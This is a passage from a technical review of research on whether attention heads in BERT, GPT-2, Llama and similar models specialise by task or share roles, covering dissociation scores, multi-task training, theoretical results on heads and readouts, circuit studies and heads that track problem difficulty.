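The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the experiment changed the format and found little effect but did not change similarity while holding the format fixed. It also used only one dataset and two partners, and AG-Pair's 56.2% is only six points above guessing, so removing its own heads could not have lowered accuracy much further. Correcting for chance raises the score from 19% to 23% with QNLI and from 6% to 9% with SST-2. The change in the score with QNLI is still the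 opposite of what the format explanation predicts.

AG-Pair is also one of the closest things to a controlled test of the claim about complexity. It uses the same texts and topics as AG News, but the model has to identify the topic of each of two items and then compare them. If complexity means the number of sequential operations, AG-Pair is more complex than AG News and, according to the claim, should share more heads with its partner. Instead, the scores rose slightly with both partners. But AG-Pair is no harder than AG News as measured by accuracy, so someone who measures complexity that way could dismiss the test.

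### Training heads to separate

Li and colleagues then tried to increase the separation. They trained a model on the GLUE tasks in the usual way for most of the run and calculated each task's top heads. For the rest of the run, often the last 10%, the only heads that a task's examples could change were that task's top heads. Parts of the model other than the heads, such as the feed-forward networks, trained as before.

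The dissociation score rose in all five models tested, and the average GLUE test score rose by 0.76 points, from 79.8 to 80.6 in BERT-base. The gain was largest on CoLA, at 3.6 points on average. BERT-large scored 60.5 on CoLA when fine-tuned on that task alone and 56.8 when trained on all the tasks. The new method raised the score to 60.0, which suggests that the other tasks had been interfering with CoLA.

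To check whether the choice of heads mattered, they compared several versions of BERT-base on the GLUE development sets:

| Training | Average score | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary joint training | 82.64 | – |
| with the least important 30% of heads removed | 82.23 | 3 |
| each task trains a random 30% at the end | 82.71 | 6 |
| each task trains its most important 30% at the end | 83.41 | 8 |

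Random lists of heads gained less than a tenth of a point, so almost all of the improvement came from choosing the important heads. The result was different when Li and colleagues moved the trained models to a new task, IMDB film reviews, with only four training examples. Accuracy was 72.2% with ordinary joint training, 77.8% with random lists and 80.5% with important heads, so most of the gain came from giving each task a list, even a random one. They suggest that even random lists reduce the conflict between tasks that pull the same weights in different directions.

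It is less clear whether the separation itself improved the scores. The most important heads are by definition those with the strongest effect on the loss, so training them at the end may help even if it doesn't make the tasks more separate. A dissociation score for the random version would help distinguish these explanations.

The tasks stayed the same while the separation changed, so how far tasks share heads depends partly on how the model is trained. *Pay Better Attention to Attention* (2021) had already shown something similar for models that handle several languages or domains, where selecting which heads to share worked better than sharing all of them.

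Timing also matters. An earlier method that restricts each task to its important heads from the start of joint training did worse in BERT-base, with a test average of 80.1 compared with 80.6. Li and colleagues think this is because heads are barely separated after pretraining, as the frozen model showed, so it is hard to pick the right ones that early.

The researchers consider their dissociation scores a lower bound because they used only one way of estimating each head's importance and removed all 43 heads at once. A better estimate, or removal in several steps, might reveal more separation. They also removed 30% of the heads for every task, while noting that the best share may vary. Using the same share throughout could affect how the tasks rank as well as the size of their scores. SST-2 seems to need fewer heads than MNLI, so a list of 43 may include many heads that SST-2 hardly uses.

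### Overlap in other models and other parts

No one appears to have repeated the dissociation experiment on BERT with a different set of tasks. The closest check is *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), which studies individual weights rather than heads. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on eight datasets together. For each task, they then searched for a small set of weights whose fine-tuned values would restore most of the task's performance when copied into the pretrained model.

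These sets overlapped very little, though the overlap was slightly greater between similar tasks, such as two sentiment tasks or two inference tasks. Copying one task's weights helped that task and a few related ones. MRPC's weights improved performance on QQP, the other paraphrase task, but QQP's weights did not help with MRPC. QNLI's weights also helped with QQP, perhaps because both tasks include questions. If so, this supports the link with task similarity and suggests that tasks can also be similar in their inputs, which a label such as "paraphrase" does not capture.

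In models trained on one task each, the same researchers found that small sets of weights worked better for simple tasks than for complex ones. With about 4,000 training examples per class, copying fewer than 8,500 weights lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 on two-sentence tasks. This fits the pruning results, but it concerns how much of the model a task needs, not whether tasks share the same parts.

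Two other studies also suggest that similar tasks share more of a model. In *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), each task's set contained 1% of the weights, and for most pairs of tasks, the shared weights made up less than 5% of the two sets combined. The sets for four sentiment tasks overlapped more. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.5%, so even a low overlap can be well above chance. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) examines the individual neurons whose activity best predicts a task's answer. It reports that tasks of the same type depend on similar neurons, and that these neurons are more task-specific in the higher layers.

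Later work on heads also finds partial sharing. According to *Head Pursuit* (2025), image datasets with related content share more of their specialised heads in LLaVA, a model that combines images and text. In *CASS* (2026), the heads most selective for each task overlapped little between most tasks but moderately between coding and mathematics. The low overlap is partly due to the selectivity score, which compares a head's contribution to a task with its average contribution and so excludes heads that contribute equally to every task.

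The same point helps explain why the sets of weights overlap so little even though Li and colleagues found overlaps of 58% to 84% for heads. The sets of weights capture only what fine-tuning changed, whereas a head can be important to two tasks because of something it learned in pretraining. Each head also has many weights, so fine-tuning could change different weights in the same head for different tasks.

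## When training produces separate heads and when shared ones

The GLUE tasks differ in format, subject, difficulty and amount of training data, so experiments on BERT can't easily show which of these differences causes heads to take separate roles. In smaller models, researchers can change one factor at a time. Heads in these models switch between separate and shared roles when the number of heads or the amount of data changes, even if the task stays the same. Either factor could therefore produce a pattern that looks like an effect of task complexity.

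### Heads per task

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model with a single attention layer, trained to work out a rule from examples. Each input contains 40 examples, each pairing a list of numbers with a result, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The input ends with a new list, and the model has to predict its result. The weights change from one input to the next, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

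Each head compares the new list with the 40 examples and takes a weighted average of their results. Two learned numbers describe a head. The first, $\omega$, sets how strongly similarity to the new list affects an example's weight, and the second, $\mu$, multiplies the head's output. When $\omega$ is small, the output is roughly

$$\mu\,\bar y+\frac{\mu\,\omega}{40}\sum_{\ell=1}^{40} y_\ell\,(x_\ell-\bar x)\cdot x_q$$

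Here $x_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ are the list and result in example $\ell$, $x_q$ is the new list, and bars mark averages over the examples. The first term doesn't help because it doesn't depend on the new list. The second is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting such a sum. If a second head has $-\omega$ and $-\mu$, the first terms cancel and the second terms add up. Training reached this solution from random starting weights. With five numbers in each list, the two trained heads had $\omega$ of about 0.127 and −0.127, and $\mu$ of about 3.5 and −3.5.

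With three or four heads, the model learned the same predictor as with two, so the extra heads did not take on new roles. In the four-head model, one head's contribution shrank to zero and the other three shared the work. So heads can be redundant or idle even when there is only one simple task.

He and colleagues then gave every example two results to predict. Each list now had six numbers. The first task depended on numbers 1 to 4 and the second on numbers 3 to 6, so both used numbers 3 and 4.

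| Heads | What the heads learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | The head serves both tasks, with $\omega$ of about 0.50 for the two common numbers and 0.42 for the rest. |
| 2 | The heads form one pair with opposite signs, which serves both tasks. |
| 3 | All three heads serve both tasks. |
| 4 | Each task has its own pair, which ignores the numbers that the task doesn't use. |

With one or two heads, a prediction for the first task also uses numbers 5 and 6, which are irrelevant to it. The model avoids this compromise when it has four heads.

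Three heads are too few to form two pairs, but the model's predictions with three heads were nearly the same as with four. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that He and colleagues found. The middle columns give each head's $\omega$ for each group of numbers, and the last two columns give its $\mu$ for each task.

| Head | Numbers 1–2 | Numbers 3–4 | Numbers 5–6 | First task | Second task |
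|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For the first task, the total weight on numbers 1 and 2 is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. The same calculation gives 3 for numbers 3 and 4, and 0 for numbers 5 and 6. For the second task, the corresponding totals are 0, 3 and 3. Each task therefore uses exactly its own four numbers, although no head is dedicated to either task. The last two columns each add up to 0, so the unhelpful averages also cancel.

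Removing head 3 would leave the first task with weights of 2, 3 and 1, and the second with 1, 3 and 2, so both would get worse. An ablation would show three task-shared heads, even though the model's predictions for the two tasks are as separate as with four heads.

The two tasks stayed the same, and only the number of heads changed. Whether heads are shared may therefore depend on the number of heads per task rather than on the tasks' complexity.

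The threshold of two heads per task probably isn't a general rule, because it comes from the need to cancel the average in this problem. The experiments by He and colleagues also covered only two tasks, and the pattern with three heads varied between runs. In an earlier analysis by Siyu Chen and colleagues (2024), one head per task was enough for each head to learn a different task, but their tasks had no numbers in common and their model had specially chosen starting weights.

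Li and colleagues' five-task BERT had 144 heads, or almost 29 per task, yet every pair of tasks shared more than half of their top heads. The ratio of heads to tasks does not explain this sharing if we count each dataset as one task, but it might if we count every operation that a dataset requires. A more complex task would then have fewer heads per operation, so the ratio and complexity would predict the same thing. Training versions of BERT with different numbers of heads on the same tasks could separate the two explanations. Each version would need its own pretraining, since BERT's heads already have roles when fine-tuning begins.

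### The order in which heads separate

The number of heads is also a factor in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), as is the strength of the signals that the heads have to detect. In the paper's setup, one token at a random position in each sequence carries a signal, and the rest are noise. The model has to output the token that carries the signal. It has one attention layer and averages the outputs of its heads. The signal is a mixture of several features, which are the same in every sequence, although the amount of each can vary.

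When one feature is constant, all the heads learn it first and change together as near copies. They separate later, as they begin to respond to features that vary. In a simulation with 10,000 numbers per token, the heads began to learn the constant feature at a training time of about 1, in the paper's units, and began to separate at about 10.

The heads pick up the varying features in order of strength. Suppose there are two features, one strong and one weak, and each can be positive or negative in a given sequence. With four heads, two move towards the positive side of the strong feature and two towards the negative side. Each pair then splits along the weak feature, which leaves one head for every combination of signs. All four heads are different, so none is redundant, but the two features share them because each head responds to both.

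With eight heads and only four combinations, some heads have to share a combination. In the simulation, some heads started on the wrong side and later switched, until the split was even.

With three features and eight heads, each head responded to all three features, and together the heads covered all eight combinations. If the number of features measures complexity, this fits the claim quite well, because each head responds to more features as the task adds them. But the number of roles a head has depends on what we count. A head that matches "both features positive" has two roles if we count features and one if we count kinds of signal.

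The mixing also depends on how the model turns scores into attention weights. In BERT, each head's weights must add up to 1, even when the input contains nothing useful to that head. Sagitova and colleagues compared this with an alternative they call Bayes-softmax, which divides the weights across all the heads together, so a head with low scores has little influence. With Bayes-softmax, heads trained on the same three-feature data tended to learn one feature each.

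A similar contrast appeared when the signal was a handwritten digit and the other four tokens were noise. With ten heads and ordinary softmax, each head mixed several digits, whereas different heads showed clearly distinct digits with Bayes-softmax. The task was the same, so its complexity can't explain the difference.

When the signal could take only a fixed number of forms, Bayes-softmax reached the lowest possible error once there was at least one head for each form. A task with more forms therefore needs more heads, but each head can handle just one form.

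Ordinary softmax may not make BERT's heads mix features as it does in the small model. BERT's heads seem able to switch off by attending to SEP, a token the small model lacks. The small model also has no later layers that could filter out a useless head's output. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads do lasting harm in their model but are harmless in models of in-context regression when there is enough data. The pressure on heads to separate may therefore depend on how the rest of the model combines their outputs.

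### How much text grammatical heads need

*Attention Head Specialization*, from the same laboratory, tested how the amount of training data affects BERT. The researchers trained BERT-Small, which has 32 heads in four layers, from random weights on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long. Within a run, they hid the same tokens every time a sequence came up, so repeating it gave the model no new tokens to predict. They used five random seeds for each set size and kept the version of each model with the lowest error on text not used for training.

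To measure how well the heads matched grammar, the researchers ran Clark and colleagues' test on 1,000 parsed sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of all grammatical parents that the best single head finds when its attention is read in whichever direction works better. They also scored each grammatical relation separately, again using the best head.

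As the training set grew, the score rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, and the model's error on other text also changed abruptly. Models trained on small sets overfitted early, before they could form grammatical heads. On larger sets, the heads appeared suddenly partway through training. This happened at several learning rates, although the researchers note that the learning rate can affect how much data a model needs to form the heads.

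The four most common relations, which include determiners and subjects, emerged at about the same dataset size. This is evidence against a simple link between a relation's difficulty and the amount of data it needs to emerge, since the best head in BERT-base is far more accurate on determiners than on subjects.

However, these scores, like Clark and colleagues', do not show whether the heads have separate roles. One head that tracked every relation would score higher overall than a set of specialized heads.

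The researchers compared BERT-Small with the model in which one token carries a signal. They could calculate how more data affects that model. In one version, two heads have to detect a constant feature and a feature whose sign flips between sequences. With little data, both heads learn only the constant feature. Above a critical amount of data, each head specialises in one sign of the sign-flipping feature.

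The reason is easiest to see when there is no constant feature and a strong penalty keeps the weights small. Let $m$ measure how far the heads have lined up with a feature. For small $m$, lining up changes the training objective by roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$ is the number of training sequences divided by the length of a token's vector, and $C$ measures how quickly the prediction error falls as the heads line up. Training minimizes the objective. While $\alpha C$ is below $\lambda$, any alignment raises the objective, so the heads stay where they are. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$, alignment lowers it. If $\lambda$ is 3 and $C$ is 0.5, the heads start to separate when there are more than six sequences for each number in a token's vector. A weaker feature has a smaller $C$, so learning it takes more data.

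When several features differ in strength, the heads therefore learn them one by one as the dataset grows. The researchers found a similar sequence in a transformer trained on artificial text, where the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions. With more data, the model used more of the groups in its predictions, starting with the most important. BERT-Small showed no such sequence for the four relations, although rarer relations might need more text.

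The calculation also showed that when the penalty was weak, the two heads could diverge before they had learned the flipping feature, because each had fitted accidental details of the training data. Different attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that heads have useful separate roles.

Redundancy that seems to come from a task's complexity could also come from too little training data. If a complex task relies on weaker signals, a dataset large enough to separate the heads on a simple task may leave them doing the same job on the complex one. More examples would then remove the difference between the two tasks.

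This is unlikely to matter much for the common grammatical heads in BERT-base, which Google trained on far more text. Even the largest training set in these experiments was less than 1% of the roughly 9 million sequences available to the researchers. It could matter more in fine-tuning, where some tasks have far fewer examples than others. A fair comparison of simple and complex tasks would use the same number of examples for each, and ideally repeat the test with training sets of several sizes.

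### More heads or a more complex readout

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, ask how many heads a layer needs for a task, regardless of how the layer is trained. The number depends on the readout, the function that turns the combined output of the heads into an answer. A layer with a complex readout can do the task with fewer heads than a layer with a simple one.

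The main example is exclusive or (XOR). For two bits, XOR is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For a longer string, it is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. A head takes a weighted average of one value vector for 0s and another for 1s. The input (0, 0) produces the first vector, (1, 1) produces the second, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the same point on the line between the two vectors.

A linear readout multiplies the numbers in the head's output by fixed weights, adds them up and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The total for a mixed input, (0, 1) or (1, 0), must lie between the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1). XOR requires the mixed totals to be above the threshold and the other two below it, so a single head with a linear readout can't compute it, even with longer vectors or more precise numbers.

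Two heads can do it. Let a 0 bit have value 0 and a 1 bit have value 1, and suppose the first head gives a 1 nine times as much attention as a 0, while the second does the reverse. The first head then outputs roughly the OR of the two bits, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1, and the second outputs roughly their AND, which is 1 only if both are.

| Input | First head | Second head | First minus second | XOR |
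|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.4 on the difference always gives the right answer. One head is also enough if the readout can square its input. A head that attends equally to both bits outputs a value $z$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The readout can then calculate $z(1-z)$, which is 0, 0.25 or 0 respectively, and a threshold of 0.1 on this result gives the right answer.

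Hsu and Xu prove a general version of this trade-off. If the readout is a polynomial of degree $D$ followed by a threshold, and the layer has $H$ heads, then computing the XOR of $n$ bits requires

$$D\times H\ge n$$

In the proof, the output of one head is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The sum of $H$ heads is then a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $H$, with a denominator that is always positive. After the readout, the result has the same sign as a polynomial of degree at most $DH$. But the XOR of $n$ bits changes each time the number of 1s goes up by one, and a polynomial needs degree $n$ to change sign that often.

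For 12 bits, a linear readout needs 12 heads, a quadratic one needs six, and one of degree 12 needs one. Hsu and Xu show that these numbers are always sufficient as well as necessary. For other functions of bits, the lower bound uses the function's threshold degree in place of $n$. This is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answer. AND and OR have a threshold degree of 1 at any input length, so length doesn't by itself make a task complex in this sense.

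They also prove a result about two tasks that share a layer. A single head with a linear classifier can find the smallest number in a list, and another can find the largest. Using one head for both requires an exponentially longer value vector or much more precise numbers, because finding the minimum benefits from attention that favours small numbers and finding the maximum from attention that favours large ones. Neither task is simpler than the other, so the pressure to use separate heads comes from this conflict. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that BERT's heads separate more when tasks are less similar.

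The XOR bound does not determine how many heads BERT needs for sentiment or inference. It applies to one attention layer that receives bits without their positions, while BERT's later layers and feed-forward networks can perform some of the readout's computation. The bound also concerns what a model could compute, and training may divide the work differently. Even so, the two-bit example counts against the claim, because AND needs one head, while XOR, the more complex function, can use two heads with different roles.

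Of these four papers, only Hsu and Xu's varies task complexity directly, by changing the threshold degree, and it involves no training. The closest comparison in trained models is Sagitova and colleagues' pair of simulations, one with two features and one with three. Both used eight heads, but they also differed in feature strength and sequence length.

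## Heads with several functions in later language models

Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, also consist mainly of attention heads and feed-forward networks. Unlike in BERT, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Maria baked two cakes", "baked" can't draw on "cakes". These models also don't need a classifier fine-tuned for each task, because the task is part of the text and the model answers by predicting the next token.

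Later language models that are not fine-tuned for each task use the same weights for all of them. In BERT, a complex task could change the heads' roles during fine-tuning, but in these models it can only change which existing roles the model uses. Studies of these models can show how common multi-role heads are and whether different tasks rely on the same heads. They can't show that a complex task made heads take on more roles, because the heads developed their roles before the model was given the task.

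### One head, several behaviours

An early example of a multi-role head, from 2023, is in a small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In some contexts it is an induction head, meaning that when a token appears a second time, the head attends to whatever followed it the first time. If a text has mentioned "Maria Lopez" and "Maria" comes up again, an induction head attends to "Lopez", which helps the model predict that name. In other contexts, the same head attends to the previous token, or from one indented line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

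Researchers wrote code templates to bring out each behaviour. They then disabled the head at the relevant token by making it attend only to the marker that begins the text. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

| What the head attends to | Head working | Head disabled |
|---|---|---|
| the token that followed an earlier copy | 93% | 25% |
| an earlier line with deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
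| the previous token | 100% | 80% |

The last row understates the effect because the correct token usually remained the first choice, even though its average probability fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Disabling the head at other tokens made little difference in any of the three tests. The head may have other roles, since many of its attention patterns in ordinary text fitted none of the researchers' categories.

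In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found a similar mix in a much larger model. They looked for heads that continue a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". For each head, they calculated which token its output would favour if it attended only to "Monday", "first", "7" and so on. A head qualified if it favoured the next item over all others in the same sequence for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

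To see what the best of these heads in Pythia-1.4B does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues ran 128 random passages of 512 tokens through the model. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average contribution. Where this made the prediction worse, they sorted the cases into four behaviours:

- **Continuing a sequence:** after "14- and", the head favours "15".
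- **Completing an acronym:** after "Microsoft Test Manager (", it favours "MT".
- **Choosing a later item:** it attends to "first" and favours "third".
- **Copying:** it favours a token that has already appeared.

Continuing sequences accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit to the predictions, and 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. Some of the categories may not be separate roles. The head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so choosing "third" after "first" may be a side effect of how it continues sequences. Its work on acronyms is harder to explain this way. Gould and colleagues considered the head the cleanest case of a multi-role head in a large language model at the time. They were surprised that it combined two roles that can both apply at the same point in a text.

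A single head can do several simple jobs, such as continuing a sequence and completing an acronym. But the model learned these jobs while training to predict text of every kind, so the results don't show whether a model trained only on simple tasks would have developed a separate head for each.

### How common multi-role heads are in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, the same number as BERT-base. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all of them and estimated that about 90% perform at least two tasks.

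They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Ideally, each pattern, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as "this sentence is a question" or "the next token is 'board', because 'board' followed this token earlier".

Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of the twelve layers and used its weights to find the ten features most closely tied to each head. One of the researchers then looked at the texts that most activated these features for all 144 heads. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, so these heads may each have a single role. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had features that seemed unrelated.

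This is an estimate and could be too high or too low. Ten features are a small sample, so a head with ten related features may have another role further down its list. Ten features that look unrelated may also have something in common that the researcher missed. The autoencoders are imperfect too. When Kissane and colleagues put the rebuilt outputs back into the model, this recovered between 76% and 99% of the performance lost by deleting a layer's attention output. They sampled 30 features per layer and could interpret 80% of them on average.

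The number of single-role heads also depends on what counts as one role. Across the models they studied, the researchers found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction". Someone who treats all of these as induction will count more single-role heads than someone who treats each token's feature as a separate role.

Kissane and colleagues checked one multi-role head, 10.2 (the third head in the eleventh layer, counting from 0), without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested two unrelated jobs: copying digits, as in a series of captions reading "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and predicting the string of characters at the end of a web address. The researchers wrote a set of texts for each job and removed the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing 10.2 did the most damage on both sets.

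The two tests confirm that the head contributes to both jobs. But a head that was the most important in its layer for every kind of text would also have come first in both, so a third test on an unrelated job would have been useful. The tests also cover only one of the 130 heads.

The 90% estimate fits the view that pretraining gives heads several functions whatever the later task. Most multi-role labels in BERT also seemed to date from before fine-tuning. We can't directly compare the two models, though, because the BERT labels describe where a head attends, while these features describe what it passes on.

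### Heads that only look redundant

Language models often have several induction heads. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and Kissane and colleagues found that they respond to different amounts of repeated text.

If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head attends to "C". In random sequences, when only one token matched, head 5.5 gave the corresponding token about 0.7 of its attention and head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. Head 5.1 gave it more than 0.7 only when two or more tokens matched.

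They also altered real examples by replacing the "A" in the repeated "A B" with a random token, so that only "B" still matched. Head 5.1's attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads overlap on long matches, but 5.1 can't replace 5.5 on short ones. Calling them both induction heads makes them look more redundant than they are, so the number of heads counted as redundant depends on how precisely researchers describe each head's role.

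The label "induction head" can also leave out what a head does in a particular task. Given "When Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave the keys to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Tom". Earlier work showed that induction heads help by signalling to later heads which name is repeated. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal also includes whether that name first appeared before or after "and".

To test this, they replaced the attention output of the two layers that contain induction heads with output from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and extra words but kept the order around "and", the model retained 93% of the effect on its preference for the correct name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The test replaced the output of whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads carry the signal.

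### Parts that several tasks share

Researchers often describe how a model performs a task by finding a circuit, a set of parts that together account for its behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task described above, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

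For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each head and feed-forward network affected the answer. A task's circuit consists of the heads and networks whose estimated effect ranks in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. They then set the outputs of one circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on new examples of every task.

Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. Li and colleagues' dissociation score for BERT uses almost the same subtraction. The gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own.

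Feed-forward networks account for much of this overlap. The six task circuits had 17 parts in common, made up of 14 of Llama-3.2-3B's 28 feed-forward networks and three of its 672 heads.

One of the three heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker that begins the text, so it may do little, like the BERT heads that attend to SEP. Another sends an average of 74% to the body of the question. Much of that goes to the words that matter most, with 34% of the head's attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in the name task. This head is task-shared, but its only role may be to attend to relevant words.

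When Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs, most heads were in only one of the two circuits. This is only weak evidence that heads specialise by task while the feed-forward networks do general work, because removing the parts found in only one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average. The removed parts include some feed-forward networks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the heads.

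Addition is easy for these models, but this result does not show that simple tasks use separate heads. The models also scored between 98% and 100% on the name and colour tasks, and the parts exclusive to those tasks were not specific in this way.

As a further check, the last column below gives the average share of a task's circuit that also belongs to another task's circuit. This column is not in the paper but is calculated from the study's counts for Llama-3.2-3B.

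| Task | Accuracy | Parts in circuit | Share in common with another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 100% | 57 | 46% |
| names | 100% | 60 | 47% |
| colours | 100% | 60 | 53% |
| easy science | 85% | 56 | 61% |
| true-or-false logic | 72% | 62 | 47% |
| hard science | 69% | 55 | 58% |

Sharing doesn't increase steadily as accuracy falls. The three multiple-choice tasks share the most, while logic shares about as little as addition, even though guessing would get about half the logic questions right. The format of the questions explains this pattern better than their difficulty does. The logic row is less reliable than the others, because removing the logic circuit did little more damage than removing random parts.

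The two science sets are a better test because they have the same format and differ mainly in difficulty. Their circuits shared 76% to 96% of their combined parts, depending on the model and method, so the parts that mattered changed little when the questions were harder. Li and Subramani did not test tasks that require several steps or a long answer, and they warn that results may differ on more complex tasks.

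All these results depend on how researchers score the parts. The figures above come from a method that follows the slope of the model's output as the question gradually changes. A second method adjusts how the calculation passes backwards through the model, and gave a larger specificity gap of 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared an average of only 23% of their combined parts, while circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when the first method found both.

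The methods' results differ most for the heads in Gemma 2 2B. For the name task, heads make up 5% of the circuit found with the first method and 81% of the circuit found with the second. A researcher who used only the first method might conclude that the task hardly needs attention heads.

### Different circuits for the same task

A model may be doing the same computation even when a single method finds different circuits in it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The input was five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word.

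They looked for circuits made of connections between parts. For each connection, they replaced its signal with the one from a text without the repetition, and removed the connection if the prediction barely changed. They did this three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed set), which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections. But connections found for only one frequency band usually helped with words in the others too. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Repeating the search with new words from the same band also produced different circuits, much as pruning left different heads in different training runs of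 BERT.

Their tests could detect separation when it existed. They trained small models to copy a word from the text after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, removing parts had already shown that the two rules depended on different groups of parts, and the circuit search found the difference.

Copying rare words is slightly harder for language models, so the rare-word version might count as a harder form of the same task. If so, the added difficulty made the circuit larger without changing what it computed. The difference was small, though, since the four larger models scored at least 92.9%.

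The result also shows that experiments that keep or remove whole heads can miss differences in the connections a task uses. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the selected parts, accuracy was up to 85 points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. They did not look for separate features within a head, so a head could still handle rare and common words differently inside.

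An earlier study of Llama-2 7B better fits the claim that complex tasks lead heads to take on several functions. As the model reasoned through problems step by step, the same induction-like heads helped it make decisions, copy information and infer rules. Heads chosen only for their role in inference preserved more than 90% of the accuracy on every subtask. These heads served several functions within a complex task, but the study had no simple task for comparison, so it does not show that complexity was the reason.

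### Heads that respond to difficulty

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mathematics problems that people had graded for difficulty. They trained a probe to estimate the grade from the vector for the last token of the problem, then calculated how much each head in the final layer pushed this estimate up or down. Four heads responded more to easy problems and four to hard ones.

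Next, they doubled the output of one group and cut the output of the other to a tenth. The table shows the probe's average estimate before and after.

| Actual grade | Normal estimate | "Easy" heads doubled | "Hard" heads doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

These changes partly result from how Lee and colleagues chose the heads. They selected heads whose output moved the probe's estimate, so increasing that output should move it further. To avoid this circularity, they repeated the experiment with a new probe trained on different problems. In Qwen, the adjustment meant to make problems look easier lowered the estimate by 0.135, but the same adjustment to random heads lowered it by 0.370. The adjustment meant to make problems look harder also lowered it slightly.

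The results were clearer in a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The chosen heads in that version moved the new probe's estimate in the expected direction, and by more than random heads did. But other heads, with outputs similar in size to those of the chosen "hard" heads, raised the estimate even more. The training had also reversed the preferences of the four "easy" heads. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear pattern of easy and hard heads.

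The adjustments also changed the length of the answers. When Lee and colleagues made the easiest problems look harder to Qwen, its answers became 14.5% shorter, which they interpret as the model giving up early. But in their later test, making problems look easier also shortened Qwen's answers, by 108 tokens on average, so length doesn't simply follow the probe's estimate of difficulty.

Lee and colleagues didn't report whether any of these adjustments changed how many problems the model solved. Their results suggest that some heads carry information about difficulty, but not that the model needs those heads to solve hard problems. They also don't show whether heads take on more roles when problems are hard, since a head could only signal difficulty on every problem. A direct test would measure how many roles each head performs at each grade. Graded mathematics problems would suit this test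 because their difficulty varies while the type of task stays much the same.

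## Crediting a behaviour to a head that has several roles

Attribution, which means crediting a model's behaviour to particular parts of the model, is easy when each head has a single role that no other head shares, because removing a head then takes away one known ability. When a head has several roles, or several heads have the same role, removing one head may damage several abilities or none. This makes the claim about simple and complex tasks harder to test, because if heads do share roles more on complex tasks, experiments that remove one head at a time will be least reliable on those tasks.

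### Two heads and two roles

Suppose only two heads matter for a task. Head 1 performs roles A and B, and head 2 performs only A. Half the inputs need role A and the other half need role B. The model gets 90% of answers right when a working head performs the role an input needs, and 50% otherwise.

| Heads working | Accuracy on A inputs | Accuracy on B inputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 90% | 90% | 90% |
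| head 1 only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| head 2 only | 90% | 50% | 70% |
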